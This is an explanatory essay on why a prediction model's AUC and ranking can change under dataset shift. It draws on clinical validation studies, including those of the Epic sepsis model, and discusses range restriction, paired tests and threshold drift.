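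A prognostic model can predict each patient's risk correctly in two hospitals and still have very different AUCs. In one hospital, half the patients have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.9. There, on average, 90% of positives come from the high-risk half and 90% of negatives come from the low-risk half. If we pair a random positive with a random negative, the positive scores higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. The two tie in another 18%, which count half, so the AUC is 0.90.

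At another hospital, half the patients have a risk of 0.4 and half have a risk of 0.6, and the model again predicts both risks correctly. The positive patient scores higher in 36% of positive-negative pairs and ties in 48%, so the AUC is 0.60. No model with the same information about the patients could achieve a higher AUC.

For any perfectly calibrated model,

AUC = 1/2 + Δ/(4m(1 − m)),

where m is the average risk and Δ is the average difference in risk between two patients picked at random. In both hospitals m is 0.5, but Δ is 0.4 in one and 0.1 in the other. A developer who saw the AUC fall from 0.90 to 0.60 might well conclude that the model had failed, when only the patients had changed.

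### The model-based c-statistic

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) shows how to separate the effect of the patients on the AUC from the effect of errors in the model. It uses the model-based c-statistic, which is the AUC a model would have in a new population if all its predicted probabilities were correct. To calculate it, a researcher uses the model to predict a probability for each new patient, draws an artificial outcome with that probability, and computes the AUC from the artificial outcomes. The researcher needs to repeat this at least 100 times to get a stable result. The method doesn't use real outcomes, so a hospital could apply it before following up any patients.

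The difference between the source AUC and the model-based c-statistic measures the effect of case-mix. The difference between the model-based c-statistic and the actual AUC in the new population measures how wrong the model's predictions are there, apart from sampling error. Nieboer and colleagues also re-estimate the model's coefficients on the new patients and calculate a refitted AUC, which shows how well the same inputs could have ranked those patients.

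They tested these measures on simulated patients with a single predictor. When the new patients varied less but the predictor had the same effect, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. In the largest samples, the model-based c-statistic was also 0.88, so case-mix explained the whole fall. In another simulation, the new patients varied more but the predictor had a weaker effect. These two changes cancelled out and the AUC stayed at 0.92, but the model-based c-statistic was 0.96. The gap between the two reflects the predictor's weaker effect, which could not be detected from the AUC alone.

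The model in that second simulation still ranked patients as well as it could, since the refitted AUC was also 0.92. With only one predictor, changing the size of its coefficient doesn't change the order of the patients. The model's probabilities were too extreme, which is a calibration problem. A gap between the actual AUC and the model-based c-statistic therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking is poor, so a user who needs only a ranking should compare the actual AUC with the refitted one.

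Nieboer and colleagues also studied a real model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies, three of which are shown here.

| Study | Actual AUC | Model-based c-statistic | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

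The model has almost the same AUC in SLIN and HIT II, but for different reasons. The SLIN patients were more alike than those in the original trial, and the model did about as well as it could with them. The HIT II patients varied more, so the AUC should have risen to 0.77. The refitted AUC suggests that different coefficients would have ranked these patients better. In APOE, the three inputs (age, pupil reactions and a movement score) predicted death much better than the model implied. Nieboer and colleagues judged that incorrect coefficients had a substantial influence in eight of the 14 studies.

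The model-based c-statistic is easy to misread. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (de Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) tests a model that predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage. The model's AUC was 0.77 in development and ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 in 14 studies. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the difference between the actual AUC and the model-based c-statistic to case-mix, whereas Nieboer and colleagues interpret it the opposite way.

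The definition supports Nieboer and colleagues, because the model-based c-statistic is calculated on the new patients and so includes the effect of case-mix. In the IMASH study, the actual AUC was 0.52 and the model-based c-statistic was 0.78. Case-mix alone would have left the AUC about where it started, so it doesn't explain the fall, although de Winkel and colleagues say it does. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, was only 0.10, so the predictions were almost unrelated to the patients' outcomes. In the IHAST study, the actual AUC was 0.71 and the model-based c-statistic was 0.68. Case-mix does explain this fall, which de Winkel and colleagues attribute to miscalibration, because all 1,000 patients had arrived in relatively good condition and so varied less.

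The measure is also unsuitable for ranking candidate models, because a model with exaggerated probabilities gets too high a value.

### Checking which shift has happened

Van Amsterdam proposes an informal check that needs only the AUC and calibration from several hospitals. If both stay the same, the hospitals probably weren't different enough to test the model. If only one changes, the result is better evidence of robustness. This check helps in reading a validation study, but it can mislead. In Nieboer and colleagues' second simulation, the relationship between predictor and outcome changed, yet the AUC stayed the same and calibration got worse, which is the pattern van Amsterdam expects from a robust diagnostic model.

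Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, developed formal tests for each type of shift. Their method, DetectShift, trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases and uses its output to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. The total divergence can be split in two ways:

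total = change in inputs + change in labels given inputs

total = change in labels + change in inputs given labels.

Covariate shift leaves the distribution of labels given inputs unchanged, while label shift leaves the distribution of inputs given labels unchanged. To test for label shift, DetectShift estimates how much the distribution of inputs given labels differs between source and target, then repeats the estimate after shuffling which cases within each class count as source and which as target. If 9 out of 999 shuffles give an estimate at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(999 + 1) = 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence that the shift isn't pure label shift.

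This test needs labelled target cases, and a developer with plenty of those could measure each model's AUC on them directly. The test is more useful for explaining why an AUC has changed. With few labels it can miss a harmful shift, so a high p-value doesn't rule one out. It can also detect shifts too small to matter when there are many labels.

Testing all the inputs is also stricter than necessary, since the ROC curve depends only on the scores. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve, the overall distribution of scores and the class frequencies together determine the joint distribution of scores and labels. So for continuous scores, the curve stays the same only if the scores in both classes keep their distribution or undergo the same order-preserving change. If a new scanner altered the borders of every image, DetectShift would detect the change, but a model that ignored the borders would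 keep the same curve.

The table treats each shift as if it happened alone.

| Shift | Does the curve stay the same? | Do the models keep their order? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies change (label shift) | Yes | Yes by AUC, though the model with the lowest expected cost can change | Compare inputs or scores within each class, using labelled target cases |
| All scores undergo the same order-preserving change | Yes | Yes, if this is true for every model | Compare ROC curves on labelled target cases; unlabelled scores show only that something has changed |
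| Subclasses grow or shrink | Usually not | Only guaranteed if one model leads for every pair of subclasses | Test the models on each subclass and monitor the subclasses' shares |
| Inputs change but the chance of each label given the input does not (covariate shift) | Usually not | Not necessarily, but no model with the same inputs can overtake one that gets every risk right | Compare inputs, which needs no labels; compare the source AUC with the model-based c-statistic; check that calibration has held |
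| The relationship between input and label changes (concept shift) | Usually not | Not necessarily | Test for a change in labels given inputs; compare the actual AUC with the refitted AUC and the model-based c-statistic |

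## How different the candidate models are

Whether models keep their order after a shift also depends on how far apart they were before it. Across the 44 chest X-ray models, held-out AUC had correlations of about 0.8 with AUC on three outside collections, but those models varied widely. A developer usually discards the weak candidates long before the final choice, which is between a few models with nearly the same held-out AUC.

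### Range restriction

Psychologists call this problem range restriction. A university that wants to check whether its entrance exam predicts success has later results only for the students it admitted, who all did well in the exam. This narrower range of exam marks lowers their correlation with later results. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* gives an example with two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The correlation between the two scores is 0.66 among everyone in the data, but only 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

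The same thing happens to models. Suppose that held-out and shifted AUC have a correlation of r over a large pool, and that both are measured in units of the pool's standard deviation. The best-fitting line then has slope r. It accounts for a share r² of the variance in shifted AUC, and scatter around the line makes up the other 1 − r². Now take a group of finalists whose held-out AUCs have only a fraction u of the pool's spread. If they follow the same line with the same scatter, the line contributes a variance of only r²u², while the scatter still contributes 1 − r². The correlation among the finalists is therefore

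r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the reverse formula, Thorndike's correction, which estimates the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. In the SAT example, u is 0.51 and the formula gives 0.41, close to the actual 0.43.

| Correlation in the pool | Finalists have 0.5 of the spread | 0.3 of the spread | 0.1 of the spread |
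|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

If the AUCs are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means that the better of two randomly chosen models on held-out data is also better under shift about 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.37, this falls to about 62%. If the candidate models were much more similar, a correlation of 0.8 would weaken substantially, while the very tight linear relationships that Miller and colleagues found for rebuilt test sets would remain strong.

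Even when held-out and shifted AUC are only weakly correlated among the finalists, the finalists can differ substantially after the shift. Suppose that both AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05 across the whole pool, with a correlation of 0.8. Shifted AUC then scatters around the regression line with a standard deviation of 0.03. The model with the higher held-out AUC stays ahead after the shift 97% of the time if two models are 0.10 apart on held-out data, but only about 57% of the time if they are 0.01 apart. Two finalists with identical held-out AUCs will differ by 0.034 on average after the shift, so the choice between finalists still matters, though held-out AUC is little help in making it.

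Held-out AUC can be good at removing bad models even if it ranks the remaining ones poorly, so it would be a mistake to infer from a low correlation among finalists that it was useless for choosing them. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called this kind of inference a "time-honoured fallacy". People judged an entrance exam by how well it predicted the order of the students who had passed, although its main purpose was to keep out those who hadn't.

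The formula assumes a straight line and equal scatter along it, but models may not meet either condition. It also assumes that the developer shortlisted by held-out AUC. Shortlisting by another measure, such as accuracy on a public leaderboard, restricts the range indirectly. For that case, Pfaffel and colleagues give a different correction, which also requires the other measure's correlations with held-out and shifted AUC.

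### Sampling error and paired tests

So far the example has treated held-out AUCs as exact. Hanley and McNeil (1982) worked out how much an AUC varies from one test set to another. For an AUC of A on n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the standard error is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₁n₀).

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. For an AUC of A, they are approximately A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A). With an AUC of 0.90 on 200 positives and 200 negatives, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and the standard error is about 0.016. The 95% confidence interval is 0.87 to 0.93, which could easily contain the AUC of every model on a shortlist.

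Suppose two finalists have AUCs of 0.91 and 0.89. If each had its own test set of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.023, larger than the difference itself. But developers normally test all the candidates on the same cases, and a test set with many difficult cases lowers every model's AUC. This shared error mostly cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is

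variance of the first AUC + variance of the second AUC − 2 × their covariance.

If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.010, and a gap of 0.02 is borderline statistically significant. An unpaired test would miss this gap, and so would comparing the two confidence intervals by eye, because both treat the errors as unrelated.

DeLong's test is a common way to allow for the pairing. For each model, it calculates the share of negatives that score below each positive and the share of positives that score above each negative. The average of either set of shares is the model's AUC. The test estimates the covariance of the two AUCs from how closely the models' shares vary together across cases, then divides the difference in AUC by its standard error. The package described in *pROC* also offers a bootstrap version, which draws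 2,000 samples from the test cases with replacement and calculates both AUCs on each. It uses the standard deviation of the 2,000 differences as the standard error.

A developer with ten finalists has 45 pairs to compare, and about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all ten models were equally good. The winner's score is also likely to be too high. With the same test set and the same correlation between errors, the best of ten equally good models would lead their average by about 0.011 by chance.

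More held-out cases reduce this luck, but they don't reduce the scatter that the shift adds. In the earlier example, the finalist that led by 0.01 stayed ahead under the shift 57% of the time, even though its lead on the source data was real. A significant result in DeLong's test is good evidence that one model is better on the source data, but much weaker evidence that it is better on the target data.

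### Evidence from closely matched models

*CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) retested, without further training, eight models that different groups had submitted to the CheXpert challenge, Stanford's public competition for interpreting chest X-rays. These models are close to a real shortlist. One new test set contained smartphone photographs of 668 X-rays from the competition's own test set. A physician photographed each X-ray on an ordinary computer monitor within five seconds, to imitate a busy clinic. The other test set contained 420 X-rays from the NIH.

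The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between a model's yes-or-no predictions and the true labels. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. On the photographs, the average over the eight models fell from 0.570 to 0.534, and every model did significantly worse than on the original images. Three of the eight were now significantly worse than radiologists. On the NIH images, none was significantly worse than radiologists and five were significantly better.

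The eight models looked rather different from one another on the photographs, and the same failures did not appear at the outside hospital. But this is weak evidence about the models' order. Two models could fall just either side of the threshold for being significantly worse than radiologists without differing significantly from each other. The radiologists had also read the original X-rays, not the photographs. Rajpurkar and colleagues give no rank correlation between the results before and after either shift, and one would hardly help with only eight models, because an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.95.

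The radiologists' scores help show whether the models did worse because the cases were harder. For an enlarged heart, the models' average coefficient fell from 0.643 on the Stanford images to 0.517 on the NIH images. The radiologists' average also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, so at least part of the models' drop probably came from harder cases.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods that use unlabelled target data to predict a model's accuracy after a shift, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. They usually measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance. They point out that most models do badly on a data set like ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because an earlier model got them wrong, and that the order of the bad ones doesn't matter. For two examples, they therefore also calculated the correlation among only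 the models with the highest predicted scores (the top 10%, or the top ten if there were fewer than 100 models).

| Target data | Rank correlation, all models | Rank correlation, predicted top models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.417 | 0.927 |
| NICO++ (objects against new backgrounds) | 0.952 | 0.455 |

The fall in correlation on NICO++ is consistent with range restriction. The formula gives the same fall if the top ten models have about a sixth of the full pool's spread. On ImageNet-A, the correlation rose among the top models, which the formula can't produce with u below 1. The formula assumes equal scatter across the pool, but the scatter there was mostly among the poor models. Each top group had only about ten models, and the two examples used different prediction methods, neither of which was the held-out AUC. Still, they show that the correlation over a whole pool can be much higher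 or lower than the correlation among its best models.

### A different task: detecting unfamiliar classes

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv had enough models to examine the best ones properly. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, they tested how well 525 image classifiers could detect photographs of classes they had never seen, using each classifier's confidence in its answer. For each classifier, they sorted the unfamiliar classes by how confident it was about them and measured its detection AUC at eleven levels of difficulty.

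They compared two measurements on familiar classes as predictors of detection. The first was ordinary accuracy, and the second was the chance that a classifier is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one. The second is also an AUC, but its "positives" are the classifier's own correct answers, so it isn't the held-out AUC of a model that separates sick patients from healthy ones.

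| Rank correlation with detection | All 525 models | Most accurate fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 to 0.73 (all but the two hardest levels) | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Ranking right answers above wrong ones | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

It would be easy to conclude that accuracy stops mattering among good models, but range restriction can explain the whole fall. If accuracy were normally distributed over the 525 models, the top fifth would have 0.47 of the full spread, and the formula would turn correlations of 0.60 to 0.73 into 0.33 to 0.45. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, so this is only a rough check.)

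The correlation in the other row rises when only the most accurate models are kept. Accuracy is nearly constant among these models, so differences in accuracy no longer obscure other effects. If the two measurements were unrelated, this alone would raise a correlation of 0.45 to about 0.55, but the top of the observed range is well above that. For someone choosing among accurate classifiers to detect unfamiliar classes, how well each one ranks its own right and wrong answers seems to be a better guide than a small difference in accuracy.

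A comparison of more similar networks found a weaker link between accuracy and detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 56 networks with the same design and training images but different training methods, and averaged the results of 21 detection methods. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 among networks less accurate than the standard version and −0.08 among the rest. The paper argues that earlier studies mixed networks of different designs and sizes, so larger networks could have produced a correlation by being better at both tasks. The pattern varied between detection methods, and with some, detection barely declined at higher accuracy.

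### What a decisive study would look like

A study of finalists would need many models from separate teams, with held-out AUCs that didn't differ significantly in a paired test on a large test set. Researchers would then test the models on several real shifts, such as other hospitals, new scanners and later years. If the shifted AUCs stayed close together, developers could choose any of the models. If the AUCs spread out, researchers would check whether the same models ranked highest on every shift. A consistent order would mean that some finalists are more robust in a way that held-out AUC doesn't measure. If the order changed with every shift, as it largely did among the near-ties that Wenzel and colleagues found, developers would have to test on data from the place where they planned to use the model.

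A second group of models, with held-out AUCs known to differ by 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03, would show how large the difference must be before the better model usually stays better under shift. The study would need about 55 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37, and more if many were closely related, like the copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different random seeds. The target test sets would also need to be large. For an AUC of 0.90, a standard error of 0.005 requires about 2,000 positives and 2,000 negatives at each site, but the pneumonia study had 39 positives from the Indiana hospitals.

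## Whether a good ranking is enough when the threshold is fixed in advance

Even if a hospital knew which model would rank its patients best, it would still need an operating threshold. Developers usually choose one on held-out data, where they can see how many false alarms each threshold causes, and keep it after deployment. As the earlier scanner example showed, that threshold can become unsuitable for new data even when the AUC stays the same.

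The threshold in that example allowed false alarms on 16% of negatives. Suppose the developer allows only 1% instead. Negatives still have a mean score of 0 and positives a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is 2.33. The table shows what happens if the new scanner raises or lowers every score by 1 and nobody adjusts the threshold. The last two columns are for 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive.

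| Change in every score | AUC | False positive rate | Positives caught | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% | 37 | 99 |
| Up by 1 | 0.921 | 9.2% | 75% | 75 | 915 |
| Down by 1 | 0.921 | 0.04% | 9% | 9 | 4 |

Staff would soon notice the rise, because they would get seven times as many alarms and only 8% would be correct, down from 27%. The fall is harder to notice, because the few remaining alarms are mostly correct, so the system seems to be working well even though it misses 91 of the 100 positives.

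Drift like this can also change which model is the better choice. For example, the model in the table, H, might compete with a model J that has an AUC of 0.90 and catches 30% of positives at a false positive rate of 1%. If the scanner raises H's scores by 1 and doesn't affect J's, H still has the higher AUC. But if neither threshold changes, J has the lower expected loss unless a miss is more than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

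### Scores that move and scores that bunch together

*The curious case of the test set AUROC* describes two problems that a good AUC on new data can hide. One is drift in the scores. The other is that a small change in the threshold may sharply change sensitivity and specificity, which happens when the scores of the two classes lie close together.

The paper's example has both problems. The paper compares sets of scores using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. The positives and negatives are only 0.04 apart in the validation data, where a developer would choose the threshold, and 0.56 apart in the test data. Each class's scores move by 0.38 between the two data sets, about nine times the gap between the classes in the validation data.

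An ordinary ROC curve doesn't show the thresholds, but the paper colours its example curves by threshold, which is an easy improvement. If the point at a 1% false positive rate has different colours on the held-out and target curves, the threshold needs to change, even if the curves have the same shape.

The paper also proposes a drift score, which is the squared distance between the validation and test values of sensitivity and specificity, summed over all thresholds. Like the AUC, this gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. A developer who has already chosen a threshold would learn more from comparing validation and test sensitivity, and validation and test specificity, at that threshold. Both methods require labelled target data.

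For the second problem, the paper suggests adding random noise to the scores and seeing how far the AUC falls. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would lower model H's AUC from 0.921 to 0.841. If all of H's scores were first divided by ten, the AUC would still start at 0.921, but the same noise would lower it to 0.556. That seems too harsh, because the rescaling doesn't change the model in any important way, and it would also cut the effect of an input disturbance, such as a blurred scan, to a tenth. The test is therefore fair only for comparing models whose scores share a scale.

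### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, supplies American hospitals with a model that repeatedly gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Epic suggested an alarm threshold between 5 and 8 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients, including 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%. Its false positive rate was 17%, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, clinicians who responded to every alarm would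 have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

A large part of the shortfall came from the ranking rather than the threshold. If the scores in each class were normal with equal spread, a model with an AUC of 0.63 would catch 32% of positives at a false positive rate of 17%, which is very close to what happened. At the same false positive rate, a model with an AUC of 0.76 would catch 52%, and one with an AUC of 0.83 would catch 66%. To catch 66% of cases with an AUC of 0.63, the hospital would have had to accept false alarms on almost half of the patients without sepsis.

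Epic blamed the threshold in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low value, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that each health system needs to set its own. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but on the same assumption about the scores, one that cut the false positive rate to 5% would have caught only about 12% of sepsis cases. EHRIntelligence describes a study of five other hospitals in which thresholds of 8 to 10 improved specificity but missed more cases.

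Some of the fall in AUC from 0.76 to 0.63 comes from a change in what counts as a positive, rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, whereas the Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones.

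*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to doubt the original curve. The AUC at Michigan was 0.87 when calculated from the highest score each patient reached before discharge. It fell to 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only scores from before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis were counted. At the threshold of 6, the share of sepsis cases caught fell from 79% to 38% to 20%. A model that uses treatment orders can get a high AUC by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is of little use to the doctor.

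Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the model, from studies that used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.

### The same threshold in other places

Later studies show that the same threshold can give very different results at different hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston that also used a threshold of 6. Over the whole hospital stay, the false positive rate was 3.5%, about a fifth of Michigan's, and the model caught 41% of sepsis cases. Drift in the scores can't explain all of this difference. The two studies defined sepsis differently, and in Houston the alarm appeared only if someone opened the patient's chart. Half of the alarms for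 patients with sepsis came after it had begun, so the 41% overstates how often the model detected sepsis early.

A change over time in the same hospitals is easier to interpret. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Becker's Hospital Review reports that patients fell by 35% while alarms rose by 43%, and that the share of patients who set off an alarm each day rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched the alarms off after nurses complained of too many. The threshold had produced a tolerable workload in February but clearly no longer did in April. Counts of alarms don't show how many were false, though, and COVID-19 patients were often severely ill.

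Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | False positive rate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% |
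| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 12% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 6% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% |

The second version had a higher AUC than the first at all four systems, even though the right threshold varied from 14 to 37. This gives some support to choosing models by AUC, but it also shows that a threshold copied from another hospital may be wrong. However, each system had fine-tuned the second version on its own patients, which gave that version an advantage over the first and probably accounts for some of the variation in thresholds.

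Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided that complication in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by testing the second version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, with a threshold of 25 for everyone.

| Age | AUC | False positive rate | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.87 | 0.8% | 35% |
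| 34 to 69 | 0.86 | 8.9% | 59% |
| Over 69 | 0.75 | 32.2% | 67% |

The first two rows look a lot like the invented scanner, with almost the same AUC in both groups but a false positive rate eleven times as high in the second. Only 54 of the youngest patients had sepsis, so the 35% is imprecise, but the false positive rates come from thousands of patients. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so even a perfectly calibrated model would give older patients higher scores and flag more of them. But these higher scores make the false positive rate depend on the mix of patients, just as it depends on the mix of customers in phone fraud. If patients over 69 rose from 23% to 50% of those without sepsis, the overall false positive rate would rise from 12% to about 19%.

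### How much data a new threshold needs

Epic's advice to set thresholds locally suggests a general defence of choosing models by how well they rank patients. A hospital can reset a threshold with a little of its own data, but it can't restore good ranking that way once it is lost, so it should pick the model that ranks best and set the threshold afterwards.

The simplest way to get a false positive rate of 1% is to collect scores for n negatives from the target data and set the threshold at the score that ranks n/100 from the top. With 1,000 negatives, that is the tenth highest score. If the scores are continuous, the true false positive rate at this threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters n/100 and n − n/100 + 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

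| Negatives from the target data | 95% range of the true false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A hundred negatives are nearly useless for setting the threshold, because it would depend on a single patient. A user who only needs to be 95% sure that the false positive rate is below 1% can use 299 negatives and set the threshold at the highest score among them. But the false positive rate would then average 0.33%, and at that rate model H would catch about 24% of positives instead of 37%.

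Stronger assumptions reduce the number of negatives needed. If the user knows that the scanner has added the same amount to every score, 100 negatives are enough to estimate that amount to within about 0.2, which keeps the false positive rate between 0.6% and 1.7%. Without that assumption, the same precision requires 1,000 negatives. If the assumption is wrong and the scanner has also increased the standard deviation of the negatives' scores from 1 to 1.5, the same method gives a false positive rate of 6%.

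Negatives are usually plentiful, and if positives are rare enough, the user hardly needs labels to set a new threshold for a chosen false positive rate. With one positive per 1,000 cases, a threshold that raises an alarm on 1% of all cases gives model H a false positive rate of 0.96%. Estimating the share of positives the new threshold catches is much harder. An estimate accurate to within ten percentage points requires about 90 positives, so if 1% of cases are positive, someone has to label about 9,000 cases.

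A large hospital could meet most of these demands. Michigan recorded about 270 encounters a day in the 2026 study, so it would collect 1,000 negatives in four days and 10,000 in a little over five weeks. That is fast enough when the shift comes from a new scanner, but perhaps not at the start of a pandemic, when the scores could drift again before the count was complete. A small clinic, or a system that looks for very rare events, might never collect enough data before the next drift.

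### When a new threshold doesn't help

Resetting the threshold can't recover performance lost because the model separates the classes less well. Suppose the mean score of H's positives falls from 2 to 0.5 while the negatives stay the same. The AUC drops to 0.638, close to that of the first Epic model at Michigan. The threshold of 2.33 still gives a false positive rate of 1%, but the model now catches only 3% of positives.

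Tied scores cause a different problem. If 3% of negatives share the highest possible score, a user can flag all of them or none, but can't get a 1% false positive rate without choosing among them at random.

Drift that affects only some cases can worsen the overall ranking, but separate thresholds can recover some of the loss if the source of the drift is known. Suppose the hospital replaces half of its scanners, and the new ones add 1 to every score. More negatives from the new scanners now outscore positives from the old ones, so the AUC falls from 0.921 to 0.896. With a single threshold set to give a false positive rate of 1%, the model catches 31% of positives. If the hospital records which scanner took each image and sets a threshold for each scanner, the model catches 37%, as it did before the change.

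The sepsis data show that separate thresholds have limits too. For patients over 69, a hospital could raise the threshold until the false positive rate fell from 32% to 9%, the same as in the middle group. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the model would then catch about 35% of the older group's sepsis cases, down from 67%. At the same false positive rate, it catches 59% of cases in the middle group. The gap arises because the model ranks older patients less well, and changing the threshold doesn't affect the ranking.

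Those who defend relying on a good ranking are therefore right that a bad threshold is easier to repair than a bad ranking. But they underestimate how hard the repair is at low false positive rates, and they assume that someone is checking. A system can miss most of its positives for a long time before anyone collects the data that would show it.

### Measuring the part of the curve in use

The partial AUC is a better summary than the full AUC for someone who can accept false alarms on only 1% of negatives. It covers only the area up to a chosen false positive rate, and dividing it by that rate gives the average share of positives caught over that range. Models A and B in the first section both had an AUC of 0.921, but up to a false positive rate of 1%, A catches an average of 26% of positives and B more than 70%.

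A simpler alternative is to report the detection rate at one false positive rate, such as the 37% for model H. This suits users with a firm limit on false positives, as many monitors of language models have, while the partial AUC suits users who know only the rough range of acceptable rates. If the curves cross, the choice of rate or range can decide which model looks better, so developers should make that choice before they see the results.

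Both measures are noisier than the AUC. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, model H's AUC has a standard error of about 0.014, but the standard error of its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is roughly 0.11, because the threshold depends on the top two or three negatives. This sample is too small to distinguish two finalists that caught 37% and 30% of positives. With 10,000 negatives, the standard error falls to about 0.04, most of which is due to having only 200 positives.

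Neither measure detects threshold drift. If every score rises by 1, model H still catches 37% of positives at a false positive rate of 1%, because the calculation sets a new threshold on the shifted data. To detect the drift, a researcher has to apply the old threshold to the new data and record both rates. In this example, the false positive rate rises to 9.2% and the model catches 75% of positives. Reporting both results for every candidate is useful because the one with the old threshold shows what a user would get on the day of the shift, and the one with the new threshold shows what they could get after resetting it.

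A developer who compares models by partial AUC on held-out data can also choose the wrong one. In the earlier example, model E was the better choice for the fraud team after the shift. But model D's held-out curve was above E's everywhere, so a developer comparing partial AUCs would still have chosen D.

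## Whether other measures predict robustness better than the held-out AUC

The partial AUC was higher for the wrong fraud detector because it is calculated from the same held-out cases as the full AUC, and those cases didn't show how the scores would change. A better measure needs extra information. Some alternatives get it by using the source data differently, others need unlabelled target cases, and the ones that take the most effort need a few labelled target cases.

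### Subgroup AUCs and stress tests

The easiest alternative is to calculate the AUC separately for each subgroup of the held-out data. If a model ranks older patients badly at one hospital, as the updated sepsis model did in Boston, it will probably do badly at another hospital that has more of them. But it is hard to know which subgroups to check. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) points out that finding one where the model does badly takes either knowledge of the field or luck.

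In a stress test, the developer alters the source data and measures the AUC again. Models F and G, for example, had the same held-out ROC curve (AUC 0.933), but G relied far more on the shortcut. A developer who suspects the shortcut can shuffle its values among the held-out cases so that it no longer predicts the label. With balanced classes, F's AUC then falls to 0.66 and G's to 0.53.

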